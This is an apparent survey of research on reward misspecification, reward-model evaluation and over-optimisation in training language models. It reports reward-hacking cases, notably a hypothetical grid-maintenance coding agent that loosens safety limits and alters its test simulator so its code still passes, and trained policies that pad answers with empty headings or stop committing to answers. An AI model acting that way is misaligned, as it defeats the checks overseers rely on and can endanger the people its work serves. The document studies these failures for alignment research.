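*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the opposite extreme, an agent with unlimited ability. In its model, a designer has preferences over outcomes. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as all the prompts, data and logs that a coding agent encounters while maintaining a company's software. The designer supplies a proxy reward once, in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer's preferences and the proxy reward are both *consequentialist*, meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it.

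They define catastrophe using two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the highest expected true reward available to a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the highest expected true reward from an agent that understands its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained reward model. If such an agent were a superintelligent robot, it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two values.

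In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could rule out this trick by changing the reward, but they argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

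In another paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) use different reference points. The first is the value expected if nobody deploys the agent. The second is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world in the block-building computer game Minecraft where every block is random. An agent's performance is half-catastrophic if it loses at least half of the difference between the two. This definition fits ordinary usage better, since a robot that knocks over a vase leaves things worse than if it had stayed switched off, but hardly causes a catastrophe. The theorems below use the earlier definition.

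### How much would the designer have to say?

The central theorem in Marklund and colleagues' first paper gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes a safe proxy must contain. They explain it with a simplified case, shown here with added numbers. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the outcomes fall into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pursue the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.

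The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in group after group. A proxy with no information about the designer's wishes would do this by luck in 1 of every 1,000 groups. Succeeding in half of the groups takes about 4 bits of information per group, or 4 million bits in all. Yet a policy chosen at random might be safe 90% of the time, because in this model policies can often lead to safe outcomes even though few of the possible outcomes are safe. The danger comes from the agent's skill in reaching whatever the proxy ranks highest.

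The general formula is

bits required ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here V is the safety threshold, and v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that level. The simplified case leaves out the standard deviation. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. p is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring the outcome about. In the example, p is one in a million, V is 0.5 and v is 0.001.

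Four million bits is only half a megabyte, a small dataset by current standards. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying a single outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones are unattainable. But D depends on how hard it is to find some safe outcome, which is often much easier than describing one completely. D grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are, so it would reach terabytes only if terabytes of detail had to be right for the outcome to be safe.

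The formula also assumes that the designer's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This assumption is false, and reward models would be useless if it were true. Marklund and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to classes of similar outcomes. Outcomes in the same class have the same true reward, and the rewards of different classes are unrelated. In this version, p is the highest chance of reaching any one class. They argue that p would still be tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, but that seems doubtful for broad classes. An agent running a power grid can nearly always reach some outcome in which the power stays on and the safety limits are unchanged. If such outcomes form a single class, p is close to 1 and the multiplier of a million or a billion disappears.

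A further assumption is that the designer's wishes are independent of which outcomes are attainable. This is hard to reconcile with Marklund and colleagues' observation, in their other paper, that the world and human wishes match. People have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, and they evolved to want what Earth provides, such as oxygen.

Real training also differs from the model in how hard the agent optimises. Developers often stop training early or keep the policy near a reference policy, then release it with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything once in use, and leave open when it would be safe. They also expect a proxy that the designer keeps correcting to do better than one fixed at the start. They write that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. The theorem makes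 no distinction between learned and hand-written rewards, but its conclusion requires an agent that maximises the reward without limit, and preferences that hardly generalise, so the theorem is better evidence about a possible future system than about present ones.

### Limited capability

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Instead of a single policy, the agent now chooses a probability distribution P over policies, so as to maximise

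λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ picks at random among the best of the ignorant policies. The number λ measures optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent simply follows P₀ and achieves the contemporary value. The theorem is that, however little information the designer can supply, there are a proxy and a positive λ with which the agent does better than that. The only condition is that some of the policies in P₀ might truly be better than others. Since the safety threshold is no higher than the contemporary value, such an agent avoids catastrophe and is useful as well.

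The proof builds a suitable proxy by taking a small fraction of the true reward and adding random noise to each outcome. The noise pushes the agent towards good policies as often as bad ones, so under slight optimisation pressure its effects cancel on average, and the small true component makes the net effect positive. The calculation works for any fixed starting distribution, so P₀ could also be a trained reference policy.

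It is optimistic to assume that noise is independent of the true reward. A learned reward often has systematic errors that more observations won't cancel out, as when an observer mistakes childcare duties for a love of staying at home. More generally, slight optimisation pressure improves the true return if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the policies in P₀, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. Developers may well be able to find a positively correlated proxy, in which case the theorem gives them reason to expect some optimisation to help.

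The result gives developers no value for λ, because its proof covers only what happens as the pressure first rises from zero. The true return could start to fall soon afterwards or much later, and a developer who sees only the proxy return would see it keep rising either way.

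## Does an accurate reward model guarantee a good policy?

Developers can't measure a policy's true return, but they can check a reward model against human judgements that they kept out of its training. A low error on that check is the usual evidence that a reward model is good. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked what a low error implies about the policy. They judged the policy by its *regret*, which runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst:

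regret = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − worst return)

Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to a dangerous question. The good answer has a true reward of 1 and the harmful one 0. The harmful answer makes up 0.0001 of the training data. The reward model scores the good answer correctly but scores the harmful one 1.1. Its expected error is only 0.0001 × 1.1 = 0.00011, but the policy that maximises the learned reward gives the harmful answer every time, so its regret is 1. Fluri and colleagues call this combination of low error and high regret an *error-regret mismatch*.

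A held-out test might miss the fault. In 10,000 fresh answers from the same source, there is a 37% chance that the harmful one never appears and the measured error is zero. The error is an average over the data, but the policy generates its own answers, and training moves it towards whatever the reward model scores highest.

### Which data would be safe?

Fluri and colleagues fix the largest error they accept in the reward model, ε, and the regret they want the policy to stay below, L. A *data distribution* gives each state-action pair's share of the data. It is *safe* if, whenever a reward model has an expected error of at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that model has a regret below L.

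Their positive result is that if every possible action in every state has some positive probability in the data, the distribution is safe for a small enough ε. A tiny average error then means the reward model is nearly right everywhere. In the chatbot example, the harmful answer can match the good one's learned reward only if the errors on the two answers add up to at least 1. The expected error is smallest when all of that error is on the rare answer, which makes it 0.0001, so any expected error below 0.0001 rules out the harmful policy.

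The allowable expected error shrinks with the probability of the rarest transition. If the harmful answer had a probability of one in a billion, the developer would need an expected error below one in a billion. A language model can produce so many answers that some will have practically no probability in any dataset, so training a reward model to the necessary accuracy could take infeasibly long.

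If the developer instead fixes ε in advance, a data distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy takes only actions that are rare in the data. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The data may contain many refusals and ordinary harmful answers but very few answers in this style, so a reward model can score such answers highly while barely increasing its average error.

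Collecting more varied data doesn't always solve this. Suppose there are 20,000 such styles. The rarest makes up at most 1 in 20,000 of the data, so scoring it at 1.1 adds at most 0.000055 to the expected error. If ε is 0.0001, no distribution is safe. Fluri and colleagues also worked out exactly which distributions are safe when the policy simply maximises the learned reward. A safe distribution must satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which in the two-answer example require each answer to make up more than ε of the data. In general, calculating these inequalities requires the environment's dynamics and the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

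Penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the reference policy gives the harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of KL divergence. If the reward model scores the harmful answer at 1.1, the best policy under the penalty gives that answer only about 3 times in 10,000. If the score is 2.5, the best policy gives it 99.7% of the time, although the expected error has risen only to 0.00025. Fluri and colleagues proved negative results for penalties in general and for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual pipeline for language models, with a KL penalty. The RLHF result requires every prompt to have a bad answer that the reference policy is very unlikely to give. They expect this to hold in practice, since language models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

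This analysis considers the worst case, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and a network that has learned to score harmful answers low in many styles may well score them low in a new style too. They leave open how much such mismatches explain real failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse). They describe their results as weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use.

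### Errors that training may never reach

Fluri and colleagues assume that the policy ends up optimal for the learned reward, with or without a penalty, but real training stops before that point. The standard methods, known as *policy gradient* methods, make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below. The size of the change depends on the gap in score and on how often the policy already gives that answer.

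Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that reward errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect the outcome of a fixed amount of training. Their proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. By their equations, if the chatbot initially gives the harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, it takes about 90 times as long to reach the point of giving it half the time as it would starting from 1 time in 100.

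Rarity therefore has opposite effects in the two analyses. An error on an answer that is rare in the data barely raises the average error, but if the answer is rare in the policy's own output, training takes a long time to exploit the error. The most dangerous errors are on answers that are rare in the data but that the policy is likely to give. Rarity in the policy's output also protects less as training gets longer, because the probability below which Shang and colleagues can guarantee that an error is harmless shrinks exponentially with training time.

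### Measuring the distance between rewards

Average error can also make a reward look worse than it is. The sweeping robot owner's reward and its potential-shaped version differ by 2 points in three of the four cases, yet they rank all policies identically. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), to ignore such differences. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) sets out the calculation. It begins by replacing each reward R(s,a,s′) with

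C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

where m(s) is the average reward in state s for a random action and a random next state, and M is the average of m over random states.

If every state and action is equally likely, then under the owner's reward m is −0.5 for a dirty floor and 1.5 for a clean one, and M is 0.5. A sweep that cleans a dirty floor earns −1, which becomes −1 + 0.75 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0. Under the shaped reward, m is 0.5 for a dirty floor and −1.5 for a clean one, and M is −0.5. The same sweep earns 1, which also becomes 1 − 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0, because the shaping cancels out.

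EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and calculates the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying one reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits the regret of optimal policies. In their experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted the return of policies trained on it, even in new environments.

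The averages in the example include transitions that never happen, such as a dirty floor becoming clean while the robot waits. A learned reward could take any value on these transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this as a weakness of EPIC, which evaluates learned rewards outside their training data.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and Gleave (2023) reported problems with earlier distances between reward functions and proposed a new family. As Skalse and Abate explain, the calculation converts the rewards to a standard form, divides each by its size, and halves the distance between the results so that it lies between 0 and 1. A small STARC distance limits how much true return a developer can lose by switching to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward. A large distance guarantees that some such switch loses a lot.

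For the chatbot, both distances are 1, the maximum. Subtracting each reward's average leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for the true reward and −0.05 and 0.05 for the learned one. After rescaling, these are exact opposites. So the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, even though its average error is 0.00011.

Both distances need the true reward, so they are mainly useful for testing reward-learning methods on tasks where researchers know it. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, tried to evaluate reward models without it. They start from pairs of recorded runs, one better than the other. They train a policy to imitate the worse runs, then improve it in steps towards the better ones, which in theory gives a series of policies in order of true quality. A reward model scores well if it ranks the policies in the same order.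 In a grid world and a continuous control task, this measure reflected the quality of reward models better than existing measures did.

The method assumes the better runs come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward. In ordinary comparison data, the better run may still be poor. The series also ends with the expert's behaviour, so it can't show how the reward model scores the strange policies a strong optimiser might find.

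### Training a new policy on a finished reward

A more direct check is to freeze the finished reward model, train a new policy on it from scratch and score that policy on the true reward, as McKinney and colleagues did in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Researchers usually report how well the original policy does, which they trained alongside the reward model.

McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Training it longer, up to 8 million steps, made it run better, but new policies trained on the learned reward did worse. They suggest that a well-trained policy produces mostly good running, so the comparisons contain little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy has to learn.

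One experiment used a small world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward only in the inner one. The original policies spent most of their time in the inner room, so the data covered little of the outer one, and the reward models sometimes gave high scores to places there. Some new policies headed for those places and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models reduced these false high scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one reward model or the average of five, so testing only them would not have revealed the difference.

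McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks were simple and that the remedies may not carry over to larger systems. They didn't find the effect of longer training in the small environments. Still, their results give some support to treating a learned reward as a means of training a policy. They note that someone who needs only a passable policy for the original environment can keep that policy and discard the reward. They don't consider this learning a reward function, because the reward has only helped to train one policy.

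Wang and colleagues object that retraining tests the learning algorithm as well as the reward. A good reward can look bad if training is unstable. The test also takes a lot of compute, especially for large language models, because the developer has to train a new policy for every candidate reward model.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers of language models mostly judge reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of test cases in which the reward model scores the best answer highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

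They first tested 113 reward models in *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers, here 16, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers on seven other tests. Best-of-N sampling is close to the benchmark's own task, since the reward model only chooses among existing answers.

A reward model's benchmark score was a much weaker guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one language model, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but compatible reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged about 60 on the nine tests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse, because the researchers had built them from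 a different starting model than the policy's or trained them on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They recommended that developers apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own starting model.

Other researchers have found even weaker links between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

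They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average, since training will usually push the policy away from those answers. This version usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them never reached 0.4. A benchmark closer to the intended use may do better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, claims a significantly higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks, for both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

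### Accurate reward models that teach badly

The link is weak partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy gradient also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to brilliant answers, −1 to gibberish, and between 0.49 and 0.51 to everything the policy writes. It may rank every answer correctly, but the gaps between the policy's own answers are so small that they give policy gradient almost no signal for improving it.

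Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*, the average squared distance between the score of an answer and the policy's average score on the same prompt. If the policy gives two answers equally often, scores of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, while scores of 0.51 and 0.49 have a variance of 0.0001. They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

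1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

So 2,500 times less variance makes the minimum time about 14 times longer. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, provided the inaccurate one gives a high enough score to one good answer. But for best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order in which it ranks the answers matters.

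They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model served as the *gold reward*, a fixed scorer that stands in for the true reward in experiments. They trained several reward models on its judgements, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed copy of the gold reward that kept its rankings but shrank the gaps between scores. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured these values:

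| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the gold reward. After one pass, the correlation with improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation was negative partly because an accurate reward model with little variance was deliberately included. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with improvement, at 0.94.

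Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. With a learned reward, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own answers produced poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several language models. Developers therefore can't choose a reward model from a ranking that ignores the policy they are training.

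Some errors in a reward model can speed up training. Shang and colleagues considered a policy that often gives a mediocre answer, worth 0.8, and very rarely the best one, worth 1. Training on the true reward first makes the mediocre answer dominant, and the policy can then keep giving it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy learns the best one without this delay. They saw something similar when training a language model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both.

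Many developers now use language models as judges that read two answers and write which is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason before deciding with judges that answer immediately. They trained both kinds to agree with a larger gold judge about short stories, then used them to train story-writing policies. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Among saved versions of one reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

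Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge, like the immediate judges, answers without reasoning first and belongs to the same family of models, so it may share their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, each with one story from each kind of policy, it preferred the story from the policy trained by an immediate judge in only 42 pairs. In one setting where the gold judge favoured a policy trained by an immediate judge, 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line.

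## What happens as a policy is optimised harder against a learned reward?

A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how far a developer can safely train a policy on it. Researchers have therefore measured the effect of training by tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the proxy reward. Often both scores rise at first, then the more trustworthy one falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This later stage is called *over-optimisation*.

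### The first measurements

Most later work builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Measuring the decline with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so they replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model throughout the optimisation.

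They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. They measured the distance from the initial policy as d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. These curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how fast the benefit wears off. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the value of d where it occurs. But KL is the square of d, and n grows exponentially with KL, so reaching the new peak would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

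Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. It gained less from training because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs could not do. Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had reported abrupt shifts in some of their experiments with hand-built proxies, which is some evidence that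 the decline isn't always smooth.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. In place of the gold reward, it used how often GPT-4 rated the policy's answers above those in the dataset.

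### Why the gold reward turns down

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then scores 1 point above average on the gold reward, on average, and noise accounts for the other point. The average gold reward therefore keeps rising as the proxy reward rises, at half the rate.

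Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, and beyond some length they stop improving or get worse. If larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately, this would also explain why they have a smaller β.

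### How much optimisation do the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the *KL budget*, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. The achievable gain in gold reward then grows roughly as

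√min(log M, K)

so the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit.

Their theory treats the policy as choosing from a large collection of possible answers. The gold reward of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Whoever picks the pairs to compare knows neither the rewards nor the prompt. The reference policy ignores rewards when it chooses an answer. Aouad and colleagues proved that no policy can beat it by more than

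σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

on average. The proof has two independent parts:

- **The budget.** The best of N draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. A policy that always picks the best of N answers, where the reference policy picks one at random, has a KL divergence of ln N. A budget of K therefore pays for a gain of about σ√(2K), and the proof shows that no policy can do better, even one that knows every reward.
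- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The most a policy can do is find the best of the 2pM.

Suppose a developer has comparisons of 50,000 pairs of answers, and 1 answer in 100 is relevant to a given prompt. Up to 1,000 of the compared answers are then relevant. A KL budget of 2 limits the gain to 2σ, and a budget of 6.9 raises the limit to 3.7σ. A budget of 20 could single out one answer among hundreds of millions, but the limit stays at 3.7σ because the developer has information about at most 1,000 relevant answers. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 4.3σ, an improvement of about 15%.

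This explains why gains stop, but not why the gold reward falls. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit if it is trained on an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data. An answer that nobody compared gets an average score, and optimising the proxy too hard brings no further gain but does no harm. A neural network, however, may score some unfamiliar answers much too high, and a policy with budget to spare can move towards those answers.

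Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold model's judgements, then evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. They optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling or a reweighting of the answers that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest gold reward.

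For the smallest proxy with error-free labels and best-of-n sampling, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse.

The gain clearly grows very slowly with data, but the evidence that it follows √log M rather than log M is weaker. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% in the same setting, and it fitted slightly better than √log M in two of the ten settings. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only about doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the two larger proxies, however, statistical tests favoured √log M.

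The experiments also tested only the theory's data limit, not its KL limit, because Aouad and colleagues looked only at the peaks. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. In the theory, judging one answer reveals nothing about the quality of an answer outside the data, but the experiments tested proxies on new prompts, where the proxies had to generalise. Aouad and colleagues used p loosely to represent how well the data carry over from one prompt to another, but they did not measure it.

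For these reasons, a developer can't use the formula to decide when to stop optimising. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, the upper and lower limits for 300,000 comparisons put the largest useful KL budget between about 6.7 and 13.3. In best-of-n sampling, that range corresponds to between about 2,000 and 1.6 million answers per prompt.

### Rubrics and legal style

Over-optimisation also occurs when the reward comes from a language model grading answers against a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. The proxy was the share of rubric criteria that a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, marked as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, the policy answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another developer, Claude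 Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The stronger judge's grade served as the gold score. It cost about 20 times as much per token, so it was affordable only for occasional checks.

For the largest model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell slightly, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. The proxy score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 points to 44, mostly because of this rise. On scientific questions the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

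Yang and colleagues take the diverging curves as evidence of reward hacking, because a judge that always scores too high by the same amount would raise its whole curve but couldn't make it turn down. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, but the late answers did look worse. Those answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as being well organised but added little content. Late in training, every answer to a scientific question also ran to the length limit, which may have cut some of them short. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so they can't say how much the size of the fall would vary between runs.

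An answer limit makes the result of another experiment hard to interpret. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy, a hand-written formula, rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, the average answer grew from 107 words to 193 and contained about ten times as many citations and legal terms. Accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

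The model mostly stopped answering the questions rather than answering them wrongly. The share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%. Because the proxy rewarded more length than would fit, responses grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which may have cut off the answer, since the instructions put it on the last line. Sahoo and Shenk can't distinguish this from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. Of the roughly 35 answers the model did give, 65.7% were right, but there were too few to show whether its legal reasoning had changed. The experiment used one model and one random seed, and its proxy was so crude that the results are better evidence about rewarding style than about learned rewards.

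### Is the decline inevitable?

A score can lose a great deal of information and still put answers in the right order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, perhaps by a lot, but the proxy ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n sampling can never make the true reward fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes reward hacking as the inevitable result of reducing complex human aims to a simple score and then optimising that score.

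The true reward can also stay level while the proxy rises. Wahi reports that automatically revising a prompt raised a judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

The shape of the curve depends on where the errors lie. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for best-of-n sampling and similar methods. In the table below, every answer is either good or bad, and the reference policy's answers are ranked from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The first four rows give one example of each shape, and the last row shows another possibility.

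| Where the good answers lie in the proxy's ranking | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 100% | Rises throughout |
| Between 50% and 90% of the way up | 40% | 60% | 35% | 0% | Rises, then falls |
| Bottom half and top 1% | 51% | 15% | 10% | 100% | Falls, then rises |
| Bottom half | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 0% | Falls throughout |
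| Between 50% and 90% of the way up, and top 0.1% | 40% | 61% | 36% | 63% | Rises, falls, then rises |

In the second row, the proxy ranks the worst answers at the bottom but some bad ones at the top. Choosing the highest-ranked of three answers usually avoids the bottom half, but choosing the highest-ranked of 1,000 almost always selects one of those bad answers.

Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable in their abstract, but their theorem also allows the other three shapes. According to the theorem, any bounded true reward changes direction at most once as n increases, but the last row is a counterexample. For best-of-n sampling, the theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top.

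The proxy score rises in all of these cases, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell them apart. Occasional checks against a better score would reveal a fall in that score, but not what further optimisation would do. The measured rises and falls are good evidence that over-optimisation is common with current reward models, but they don't show that every imperfect reward leads to it.

### Gold models and human judgement

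A gold model supplies as many consistent judgements as researchers need, so they can change the size of the reward model or the amount of data and see how the peak moves. Doing this with human judges would be very expensive. The gold model is also the standard that the proxy was meant to copy, so if the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the policy has got worse by that standard.

People's ratings might not peak where the gold score does. Gao and colleagues point out that over-optimisation can arise from a mismatch between the reward model and its labels, or between the labels and what people want. Their experiments measure only the first, because they define the gold model's labels as correct. They also warn that different reward models may make similar mistakes. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the gold score can keep rising after people would find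 the answers too long.

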